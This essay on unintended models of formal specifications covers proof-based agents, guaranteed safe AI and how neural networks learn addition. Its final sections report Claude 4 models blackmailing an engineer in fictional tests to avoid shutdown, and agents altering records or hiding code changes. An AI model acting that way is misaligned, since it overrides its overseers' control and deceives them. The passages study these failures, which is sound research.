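Elad and colleagues tested FEST on 21 examples, and it found an infinite counter-model for every one. The solvers Z3 and cvc5 and the theorem prover Vampire failed on all 21, either running out of time after ten minutes or returning "unknown". FEST took less than a second on each of the 13 examples about linked lists. The other eight were protocols, and the slowest took a little over two minutes. They included versions of Paxos, a widely used method for getting a group of computers to agree on a value. Paxos works in rounds, and its usual invariant has a counter-model with an infinite chain of rounds. The fault lies not in Paxos but in the first-order description, which does not say that only finitely many rounds have taken place.

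Programs can compute all the functions in these structures, so by Tennenbaum's theorem none of the structures is a nonstandard model of PA. The search succeeds because the engineers' theories contain so little induction. After the user suggested two formulas for addition to try, FEST took about five seconds to find a model in which addition is not commutative. PA's full induction schema would rule out such a model.

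Later work suggests that rogue models explain many of the failures that users see. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Elad, Murali and Shoham, 2025) studies separation logic, which engineers use to reason about data in a computer's memory. One of its examples, which a single induction proves, is the claim that if a list runs from cell a to cell c, and c points to a further cell b, then a list runs from a to b. The definition of a list adds cells only at the front, so unfolding it never reaches the link between c and b. In the rogue model, an endless chain of cells leads away from a and never arrives at c. "A list runs from here to c" can still be true of every cell in the chain, because each cell only needs it to be true of the next, while "a list runs from here to b" is false of every cell.

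They applied their tool to more than 700 claims. It found infinite rogue models for up to 92% of those that needed more than unfolding. No tool could find every rogue model, because such a tool, combined with a complete proof search, would decide every claim in their logic, and they prove that this is impossible.

A counter-model gives the user a clue about which induction axiom is missing, but the user still has to write the axiom. *Axe 'Em* (Elad and Shoham, 2025) presents a tool that automates this step too. In examples about protocols and linked lists, it finds the induction axioms needed to remove the spurious states.

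### Checking a structure instead of a theory

Model checking, another approach to verification, avoids unintended models because it starts from a structure rather than from axioms that other structures could also satisfy. The engineer gives the model checker the system's possible states and the transitions between them, and the model checker determines whether a requirement is true of that system.

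If the system has finitely many states, this also settles requirements with "eventually". Suppose a device has 1,000 states and its current state determines the next. If it has not switched off within 1,000 steps, it has been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same cycle forever and never switch off. "Eventually off" is therefore equivalent to "off within 1,000 steps", and the number of states provides the time limit that the requirement lacked.

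A finite structure can still be too large to check one state at a time. A device with only 100 bits of memory can have about 10³⁰ states, although model checkers can treat large groups of states together. A protocol that has to work for any number of computers is not a single finite structure. Engineers can check it for three computers or five, but they may want a proof that covers every number.

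First-order logic can describe networks of every finite size at once, but the description also fits networks with infinitely many computers. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) points out that a requirement may be true of every finite network and false of some infinite one. Its method uses a first-order prover to show that any network above some fixed size can be simulated by a smaller one, so only networks up to that size need to be checked.

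Model checking still depends on the engineer's description of the system. If the transition table omits a way the real device can fail, a result that is correct for the table may be wrong for the device.

### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A specification can also fail without any unintended model. Murali and colleagues discuss the claim that if x is sorted, then insert(x, k) is sorted. This requirement is sensible, and their function meets it, but so does a function that ignores x and k and always returns the empty list. A proof that the second function meets the requirement would be short and correct, and it would concern only ordinary finite lists.

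We could add that the set of elements of insert(x, k) must consist of k and the elements of x. This excludes the empty list, but not a function that drops repeated elements, because the set is the same however often an element occurs. If the numbers were payments and two customers had each paid 30, one payment would disappear. We can fix this by requiring k to occur once more than it does in x, and every other number to occur as often as it does in x. For a sorted x, only one result is then possible, but the requirement still does not limit how long the function takes to produce it.

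Hoare's triples have a similar gap, since {P} S {Q} is true of any program S that never stops. The program "while true do skip", which does nothing forever, therefore satisfies every triple. To exclude it, the engineer has to require separately that the program stops.

A proof checker cannot detect such mistakes. It checks that a statement follows from certain axioms and definitions, but someone still has to judge whether the statement expresses what people wanted. A programmer writing an insertion function is unlikely to make it return the empty list every time. An automated search for any function that provably meets the requirement could easily find this one, because it is one of the simplest that do. One way to find such gaps early is to write deliberately bad programs and see whether the specification excludes them. Second-order logic would not help, and neither would requiring the model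 to be computable, because the unwanted programs meet the specification in the intended model itself.

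## Objectives for AI written in first-order logic

An AI system that plans its own actions is also an automated search for something that meets a requirement. If its designers write the objective as a first-order theory, unintended models might seem to leave the system too much freedom:

1. A first-order theory states an AI system's objective.
2. The theory has unintended models.
3. The AI system may satisfy the theory in one of those models instead of the intended one.
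4. Therefore, the theory does not fix what the AI system will aim for.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published an argument that applies Tennenbaum's theorem to the objectives of AI systems, although several writers have argued on other grounds that no formal objective can be adequate.

Premise 2 is true of every theory with an infinite model. Premise 3 is harder to judge, because an AI system acts in the world and does not usually choose a model of its theory. Whether the premise is true depends on what the system does with that theory. Tennenbaum's theorem may look like a defence, since an AI system is a program and no program can compute addition in a nonstandard model of PA.

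### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester can propose another action, but it must supply a proof that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. Expected utility is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. The agent checks the proof in a theory such as ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. If the proof is correct, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. Premise 1 is true of this agent because it never calculates an expected utility and has only a definition of it in the language of set theory.

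Premise 3 is false of this agent if the axioms are true. Everything the theory proves is then true in the intended model, so the agent never does worse than its default. Unintended models can only reduce what the theory proves. Suppose the objective is to water a field without ever flooding it, and the pump is built to flood the field if a search finds a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the pump is safe, but ZFC does not prove that it is safe, so the agent leaves the pump off and the field stays dry.

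Discounting the future removes most of this problem. If each step counts half as much as the one before, all the steps after the first 21 together carry less than a millionth of the total weight. Fallenstein and Soares show that, with discounting, "this action is at least as good as the default" becomes an "at every step" sentence, as long as a program can calculate the utility of each step. It means that, however many steps we calculate, the highest total utility the action could still reach is at least the utility the default has already accumulated.

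A consistent theory containing PA never proves such a sentence when it is false. And if the action is strictly better than the default, a long enough calculation will show it, so a proof exists. The agent can therefore miss only exact ties, where either choice is equally good. The drawback is that the agent gives almost no weight to a flood in the distant future.

Tennenbaum's theorem adds nothing to the agent's safety, because a sentence proved from the axioms is true in all their models, computable or not. Telling the agent to consider only computable models of PA would not recover the missing proofs either, because the agent could not follow the instruction. By the theorem, these models are all standard, so the sentences true in all of them are exactly the truths of arithmetic, and no program can list those.

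### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked in 2013 how an agent of this kind could approve a rewritten version of itself. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to show that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, that theory must show that whatever it proves is true. It would then prove its own consistency, but by the second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. Löb's theorem is a stronger result, by which a theory proves "if this theory proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. An agent that reasons in ZFC therefore cannot use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

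Simply letting the agent trust its successor is worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

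If the theory has an axiom of trust, which states outright that whatever the theory proves is true, it is inconsistent and proves everything. If a consistent theory supported the same reasoning, it would prove that the agent presses the button at some step, although the agent presses it at no standard step. In every model of this theory, the agent would press the button at a nonstandard step. Of these designs, this one comes closest to an agent that satisfies its objective only in an unintended model. The cause is the axiom of trust, which excludes the intended model because it is false there.

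A deadline would prevent the paradox. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that the paradox needs an endless chain of successors. If the button has to be pressed by step 1,000, the agent at step 1,000 cannot leave the job to a successor.

An agent that reasons in ZFC also presses the button, because it cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the obstacle as ZFC's way of avoiding the paradox, and they look for agents that can approve good rewrites without reintroducing the paradox. One method uses a series of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds axioms stating that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on, but after seven rewrites the agent is using ZFC and has to stop rewriting itself.

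In a different, infinite series of theories, each theory can prove that the next is sound for claims of the form "for every t, the AI system does not destroy the world up to time t". These are "at every step" sentences. The button goal is a "there is a step" sentence, and a theory's consistency is not enough to make it sound for sentences of that kind.

Later researchers have mostly studied approaches that do not rely on proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own design. However, Fallenstein and Soares mention a probabilistic system that runs into almost the same paradox about the button.

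### A planner that looks for a model

Some planners translate a problem into a set of formulas, search for a model (a structure that makes all the formulas true), and extract the plan from it. Premise 3 makes sense for these planners because they actually choose a model.

Suppose a robot is in room A and should end up in room B, but the door between them is locked. An engineer doesn't know how long the plan will be, so the theory leaves the number of steps open:

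- The steps are in a linear order, with a first step 0 and a last step e. Every step except e has a next one, and every step except 0 has a previous one.
- At each step the robot is in exactly one of the rooms. At step 0 it is in A.
- The robot is in the same room at any step and at the next.
- Goal: at step e the robot is in B.

No real plan meets these conditions, but an infinite structure does. Its steps are 0, 1, 2, … followed by …, e − 2, e − 1, e. The robot is in A throughout the first part and in B throughout the second. As in the extra runs that Cousot describes, no step in the first part comes immediately before a step in the second, so the robot never changes rooms between one step and the next. A planner that accepts any model of the theory could return this structure as a solution.

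A robot that tried to carry out the plan would follow the first part and stay in A forever. This plan is only useless, but others could be dangerous. Suppose the task is to boil water and finish with the heater off, and the heater has no working off switch. No plan can do this in the intended model, so the robot should leave the heater alone. In the unintended model, the robot switches the heater on at step 1, and the heater stays on for the rest of the first part and is off throughout the second. If the robot followed this plan, the heater would stay on until something else stopped it.

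Tennenbaum's theorem does not exclude these structures, because the theory has no addition or multiplication, and a short program can compute the order of the steps and the robot's location at each. Induction does exclude them. If the engineer adds the axioms of PA, with induction for "the robot is in A at step t", the theory implies that the robot never leaves A, and the planner's conditions no longer have a model.

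Some impossible goals can still be satisfied in models of PA. For example, if a lamp comes on only when a search finds a contradiction in PA, then "the lamp is on at the last step" is true in some models of PA, all of them nonstandard. Tennenbaum's theorem does offer some protection here, because no program can output such a model together with its addition. A planner that had to do so would never return a false plan for the lamp.

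This protection is weak because a plan does not need to include addition. It needs only the order of the steps and what happens at each, and a program can compute both. For example, the lamp could be off at every step before some nonstandard step and on from then on. A program can even compute a complete model if the planner uses Pakhomov's relation S instead of + and ·. A planner might also accept a goal because it is consistent with the theory, without producing a model.

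Practical planners avoid the problem more simply. In the method that Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced in 1992, the planner fixes a number of steps, say 20, and uses a true-or-false variable for each fact at each step. Any assignment that satisfies the formulas describes an ordinary plan of 20 steps. If there is none, the planner tries a larger number. For the locked door it can soon stop, because there are only two possible situations and a shortest plan never visits the same one twice.

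### A program that scores outcomes

A route finder adds up the minutes for each stretch of road and picks the route with the smallest total. Its objective is a program that turns a description of a route into a number. The program doesn't use axioms about numbers when it runs, so there is no theory that an unintended model could satisfy.

An engineer could describe the route finder in PA, and on some unusual map it might finish in some models of PA but not in others. If it actually finishes, its answer is the same in every model. If it runs forever, it returns no route, which is an ordinary fault rather than the choice of a nonstandard route.

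The route finder works with standard numbers because it operates on finite rows of digits in a computer's memory. One could also argue from Tennenbaum's theorem that the numbers are standard because the program can add them, but the theorem is unnecessary.

The protection disappears if the score depends on something the program cannot calculate. Suppose an AI system gets one point if a certain device ever switches off and none if it runs forever. No program can calculate this score in general, so the system has to reason about it from a theory, which puts it in the same position as the agent that relies on proofs.

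Premise 3 is therefore true of some planners and false of the other two designs. But the route finder can still send a driver down a closed road if its map is wrong. In that case, its numbers are standard but describe the roads incorrectly.

### Two people and two robots

An objective for an AI system usually includes words for things other than numbers, such as people and robots. Hilary Putnam argued that no set of sentences can fix what those words refer to either. One version of his argument, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*, starts with an ideal theory that passes every test we can think of. Suppose the theory is first-order and consistent, and correctly implies that the world is infinite. By the completeness theorem it has a model, and by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem it has one of the same size as the world.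 We can pair the elements of that model with real things and let the theory's words refer to those things. Every sentence of the theory is then true of the world, whatever the world is like. Anyone who believes the theory could still be false has to explain why this is not the intended interpretation.

Another form of the argument also works in a tiny world. Suppose the world contains two people, Ada and Ben, and two robots, Rex and Tik. Rex helps Ada, and Tik helps Ben. The objective is that every person has a robot that helps them:

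∀x(Person(x) → ∃y(Robot(y) ∧ Helps(y, x)))

Now swap Ada and Rex in the interpretation of every word:

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | Ada | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Ada |
| "Ben" | Ben | Ben |
| "Tik" | Tik | Tik |
| "person" | Ada and Ben | Rex and Ben |
| "robot" | Rex and Tik | Ada and Tik |
| "helps" | Rex to Ada, Tik to Ben | Ada to Rex, Tik to Ben |

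"Rex helps Ada" is still true, because "Rex" now refers to Ada, "Ada" refers to Rex, and "helps" now holds from Ada to Rex. "Rex is a person" is still false, because "person" no longer applies to Ada. The objective is still true, because the "persons" are now Rex and Ben, and each has a "robot" that "helps" him.

The same is true of every other sentence, because the swap is an isomorphism. Adding axioms therefore cannot distinguish the two structures, and neither can a categorical theory or second-order logic. Tennenbaum's theorem cannot either, because it only distinguishes structures that are not isomorphic.

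Whether a designer should worry that the AI system will serve Rex instead of Ada depends on how the swapped words apply when the facts change. Suppose Rex breaks down. In the ordinary sense, Ada no longer has a robot that helps her, so the objective is false. If we apply the swap to the new facts, "helps" no longer holds from Ada to Rex, so the objective is false in the swapped sense too. The same situations make the objective true in both senses, so a system that achieves it in one sense also achieves it in the other. Putnam's 1981 version of the argument applies the swap to every possible situation in this way, so it raises a question about reference but gives the designer nothing to fix.

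A dangerous reinterpretation would agree with the ordinary interpretation today and differ from it later. For example, if "helps" stood for a fixed list of pairs, the objective would remain true after Rex broke down, and nobody would repair Rex.

### Contact and natural properties

In causal theories of reference, a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection to our use of it. People learned to use "Ada" because of Ada, not Rex. David Lewis and Michael Devitt replied to Putnam's "just more theory" move that the causal connection itself limits what words refer to, whether or not anyone has a theory about it.

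This reply seems right for a machine. Suppose a camera sets the variable "person present" to true when Ada walks in. Reinterpreting the machine's sentences does not change the wiring that does this, because the wiring is not a sentence.

But contact still leaves several things that the symbol could refer to, because the camera responds to Ada, to the light from her face, and perhaps to a photograph of her. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses a similar example from W. V. Quine to discuss whether an AI system that speaks English means the same by its words as we do. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit", because anyone who points at one also points at the other.

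Lewis's own solution, from 1984, was that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them are really alike. Among the interpretations that fit our use of a word, the most natural is the right one. In the swapped interpretation, "person" applies to one robot and one human, who have little in common, so Lewis would reject it. However, if we swap Ben and Tik as well, "person" applies to exactly the robots and "robot" to exactly the people. These groups are as natural as the original ones, so we need some form of contact to rule this interpretation out.

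Lewis's proposal is also about what words mean, and it does not guarantee that a machine will behave in line with those meanings. A detector that responds to an unnatural mixture of faces and posters will keep doing so even if "person" refers to people.

### A goal in a new description of the world

An AI system may also come to believe that the things its objective refers to do not exist in the form it assumed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a system that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system adopts quantum physics, its new description of the world may not include atoms, and it is unclear how to apply the old goal.

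de Blanc worked through a small case. A system believes that it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looked for two translations between the old and new descriptions, one in each direction. They should allow each description to predict, as accurately as possible, what the other says about the effects of every movement and about what the system will see.

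The translations can be uncertain. In the best result from ten runs of a simple search, the new right end corresponds to the old right end with near certainty, and the middle location corresponds to each of the two old inner locations with probability about one half. The translated goal assigns 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other location, as most people would expect.

The translation depends on both descriptions referring to the same movements and observations. De Blanc required it to respect the structure of the two descriptions and ignore how they label the locations. If structure meant only which locations are adjacent, the translation could equally well match the right end of one corridor with the left end of the other.

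A corridor with four locations is a finite structure, so we can write a categorical theory of it. The problem arises because the real corridor is a different structure from the one the theory perfectly describes, not because the theory has unintended models. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt, and it becomes impractical for larger cases.

Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the system perceives, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the description of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world, the signal is only a stand-in for it, and the system might manipulate the signal.

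### Guarantees relative to a world model

Formal objectives also have a central place in a programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for the specification relative to the world model. (A world model here is a description, so a logician would call it a theory or a structure, depending on how someone writes it.)

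When the verifier produces proofs, unintended models can do no more harm than they do to the agent that acts only on proofs. The assumptions behind the proofs are a bigger worry. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to meet the specification for n steps will actually meet it with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a million and 100,000 steps, that is about 90%. The bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The specification would therefore need a deadline even if nonstandard models were not a concern, and a deadline also excludes nonstandard steps.

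Dalrymple and colleagues also recognise that words such as "harm" are hard to connect to the world. They rank approaches to writing specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where it contains everything people might want. At level 4, the specification is written in logic, but neural networks determine which physical states count as instances of a concept. This connects the words to the world to some extent, but a proof about "harm" is then a proof about whatever the network classifies as harm. If designers replace harm with something easier to measure, the measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises it.

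Some tasks need no definition of harm. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also suggest that AI systems could help improve specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A designer could then notice an unintended reading before a machine acts on it.

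In 2024, writing the proofs was a serious obstacle because proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work. The proposal was to train AI systems to do most of it. By late 2026, AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of several famous open problems in mathematics, so a shortage of skilled provers is now a weaker objection. But people may still be unable to describe a household or an economy accurately enough for a proof to be useful. The more ambitious examples in the 2024 paper, such as household robots and medical diagnosis, depend on such descriptions.

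### What the impossibility claims assume

Several recent works argue that adequate formal objectives, or proofs that AI systems meet them, are impossible. Do any of them need nonstandard models?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues that facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, and that any fixed statement of values will stop fitting a world that AI systems keep changing. For example, a system may have to ask for consent, which at first means explicit approval. If it later becomes so close to its users that they approve whatever it suggests, their approval is no longer a free choice, and the original rule does not specify which one matters. These problems could arise even if the rule had exactly one model.

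Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, cites Putnam, Quine and Kripke as background but does not base its arguments on their work. Young treats harm as a random variable, measures the uncertainty about it by its entropy, and concludes that a specification always carries too little information to remove that uncertainty. This argument relies on the data processing inequality, which shows only that processing cannot add information. The conclusion also requires assuming that the specification leaves some cases of harm unsettled, which is most of what Young set out to show. Young also proves that a simplified form of checking one's own interpretation of ambiguous terms is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large class of search problems with no known method that is efficient in general. This result applies to finite lists of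 terms with two meanings each.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a theorem that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on an input nobody tested. The proof assumes only that some input is untested. Like Kripke's deviant adder, the policy departs from the intended behavior in the ordinary world, and a further test could reveal it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) does mention nonstandard models. It correctly describes the choice designers face between first-order logic, which has a complete proof system, and second-order logic, which can single out the natural numbers. But it also says that first-order logic is too weak and "does not contain PA", although PA is a first-order theory.

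The mistake does not affect the theorems, which depend on other results. One is Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input–output behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). Rice's theorem would hold even if everyone had a perfect grasp of the standard model, and it does not prevent engineers from building a particular program together with a proof that it is safe.

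Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is more closely connected with unintended models, because a true sentence that a theory cannot prove is false in one of them. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier will either miss some safe systems or be inconsistent and issue false certificates. The agent with the pump suffers the first of these failures. But a consistent verifier can also issue false certificates. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, and it certifies a shutdown that never happens.

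For finite hardware, Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a machine's run, laid out on a finite grid of steps and memory cells, with a sentence that has a finite model exactly when the machine stops. So no general method can prove every safety requirement that holds for all finite configurations. A program can check a first-order requirement for one given configuration, though this may take impractically long. Every structure in this argument is finite, so none contains a nonstandard number.

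## Where the analogy with learned systems breaks

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding with billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers train these systems rather than giving them an objective written as axioms. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a finite collection of examples or score well on some measure of success. The network's behavior on other inputs depends on the examples, the measure and the training method, and no theory states what it should do there.

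Training data and axioms do have something in common. Many networks fit the same examples, much as many structures fit the same axioms. But the comparison soon becomes strained:

| | First-order theory | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Axioms | Examples, a measure of success, a training method |
| What can fit it | Many structures | Many settings of the weights |
| What stays open | The structure, and sometimes the truth of a sentence | Outputs on inputs outside the training data |
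| Does anything choose among the candidates? | No | Yes, training ends with one setting |
| Can one calculation reveal a departure? | No, if the theory is PA | Yes, on the right input |

Once training is over, the weights are fixed, so anyone who has the network can run it on a new input and see the output. (A language model's output is usually partly random, but the weights fix the probabilities.) The axioms of PA don't single out one of their models in this way.

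Every nonstandard model of PA gives the right sum for any two ordinary numbers. But a network that has learned something other than addition, like the speaker in Kripke's puzzle, gives a wrong sum for some pair that one could write down.

### Addition on a finite machine

A network is a program, so by Tennenbaum's theorem no network can compute addition in a nonstandard model of PA. We learn little about real networks from this, because they run on machines with finitely many states, and such machines do not satisfy PA.

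An adder that stores each number in 8 bits can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 255. In binary, 255 is 11111111, and adding 1 gives 100000000, which has nine digits. The adder drops the leading 1 and keeps 00000000, so it computes 255 + 1 = 0.

In arithmetic modulo 256, 255 + 1 = 0, so zero is a successor and axiom 1 of PA is false. The other axioms are all true: different numbers have different successors, sums and products obey the usual rules modulo 256, and induction holds because counting up from 0 reaches all 256 numbers.

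An engineer could rescue axiom 1 by making the adder stop at its largest number, so that 255 + 1 = 255. But then 254 and 255 have the same successor, and axiom 2 is false. No cleverer design would help. Axioms 1 and 2 together require 256 different successors, none of them 0, and there are only 255 other numbers. The same count rules out every finite structure. (Priest's finite models escape it only because his logic lets a sentence be both true and false.)

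With more memory, failure occurs only on longer sums, but it still occurs. A language model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so there is a longest sum that anyone can give it.

A finite machine's errors occur at ordinary numbers, so one could in principle find them all by trying every input. A computer can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs to the 8-bit adder in an instant, but there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many to check. Testers have to pick a few, and whether the results hold for the rest depends on the method the network has learned.

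### What networks that add have learned

The earliest detailed answers came from tiny networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. The 8-bit adder does the same thing on a clock with 256 hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) recount this work in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In 2022 Liu and colleagues found that small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, get new sums right when they learn to represent numbers as points on a circle. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues explained the method the network uses, now known as the "Clock". The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2.

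In the same year, Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers do modular addition by a different method, called the "Pizza". So correct answers on a task don't show which method a network uses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in three medium-sized language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, the representations of the numbers lay close to a kind of helix that combines a straight line, which tracks size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers corresponds to the last digit.

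To test whether the networks use the helix, they changed the first number in a sum, replaced the network's representation of the new number with the helix value for the original one, and measured how much this restored the original answer. In GPT-J, the helix value worked nearly as well as the original representation. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same representations, so the helix is probably only part of how the networks represent numbers.

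Other researchers describe the same ability differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position. Nikankin and colleagues, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, found a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons instead of one definite algorithm.

Accuracy on sums below 200 is weak evidence of accuracy on longer ones. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems pairs of random numbers with between 1 and 100 digits, 100 pairs for each length, and asked for only the sum. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and at 20 digits most systems already made a noticeable share of errors. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, which usually wrote a short program to do the addition. Its few mistakes came from not using the program or from copying the result wrongly. The systems tested are now more than a year old,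 so these results are better evidence of the kind of error than of today's accuracy.

Most of the addition errors were of two kinds. Sometimes the system misaligned the two numbers by a few places. In other cases it carried a 1 from a column that added up to only 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Together these account for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because it reads digits in groups of three, although addition itself doesn't depend on such groups.

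The carrying errors looked largely like independent accidents. If the system gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting a sum with n such columns right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Sums of 75-digit numbers typically have 15 borderline columns, so with p at 2% the system would get about 74% of them right.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of such accidents. It studies Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens and units add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, and the carry into the hundreds is the whole part, 1. The paper finds that the network's internal states vary smoothly with this quantity, and proposes that the network estimates it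 with some noise and then rounds down. A small error at 1.51 doesn't change the carry, but at 1.98 it can raise the carry to 2 and make the digit too large by one.

This would also explain why the systems in Bie and colleagues' tests so often made errors on columns of 9 and 10. Wen and colleagues could often recover the right digit from the network's internal state even when its output was wrong, and they used this to correct errors as they happened.

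Some networks do seem to add exactly. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small transformers trained from scratch on addition and subtraction, many of them more than 99.999% accurate. Its experiments indicate that they use exact algorithms, which people can follow step by step. The larger networks could also have learned an exact method, but their training did not produce one.

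### When a goal carries over wrongly

In arithmetic, everyone agrees which continuation is right. When developers train an AI system to have certain aims, the training examples may fit several aims equally well, and the difference may appear only in a situation the examples don't cover.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a small case from conversations in which an AI system prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences would fit someone who likes affordable things, someone who likes American things, or someone with no wider values who simply likes those cheeses. The researchers first trained one copy of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on the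 same cheese conversations.

After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The cheese data was consistent with either broader value, and the documents each copy had read earlier determined which one it learned. The documents did this by changing the weights that the cheese training started from, whereas an axiom would have ruled out one of the values.

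In a more serious case, which nobody intended, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. This happened in fictional scenarios where they worked on their own, with tools such as company email, and faced replacement. They had learned harmless behaviour almost entirely from conversations, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in this safety training. It suggests that in situations the training doesn't cover, the network falls back on what it learned from its pretraining text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one such scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

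It is therefore unclear whether these systems had a survival goal that had never shown in their conversations or were continuing a familiar kind of story. Either way, their good behaviour in conversation had not carried over.

Anthropic's researchers first trained the AI on thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, using only examples in which it behaved well. This cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well on the tests and better on a broader assessment.

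That broader assessment matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the test result without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later systems in unfamiliar situations. In follow-up work, Anthropic found other failures in simulated workplaces, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change.

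### Intended behaviour in prose

Li and colleagues' documents explained a "Model Spec", a text in which a developer describes how its AI systems should behave. OpenAI publishes one, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". This spec is formal only in the sense of being official. It is written in English and has no rules of proof, and nobody could say which structures make it true.

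OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as AI systems do more, they meet situations their instructions do not mention, and there they need to understand what people intend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits remain only where people need protection.

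The new text also warns against going too far in guessing what users want. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a system that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users "did not fully anticipate", but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the system may point out that they could regret it, and should then leave the decision to them.

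If the axioms of a first-order theory neither prove nor refute a sentence, they contain nothing about what their author would have wanted. A prose specification can include an instruction to work that out, but only a reader who already understands the language can follow it. A network gets whatever understanding it has from earlier training, so the specification cannot give its own words their meaning.

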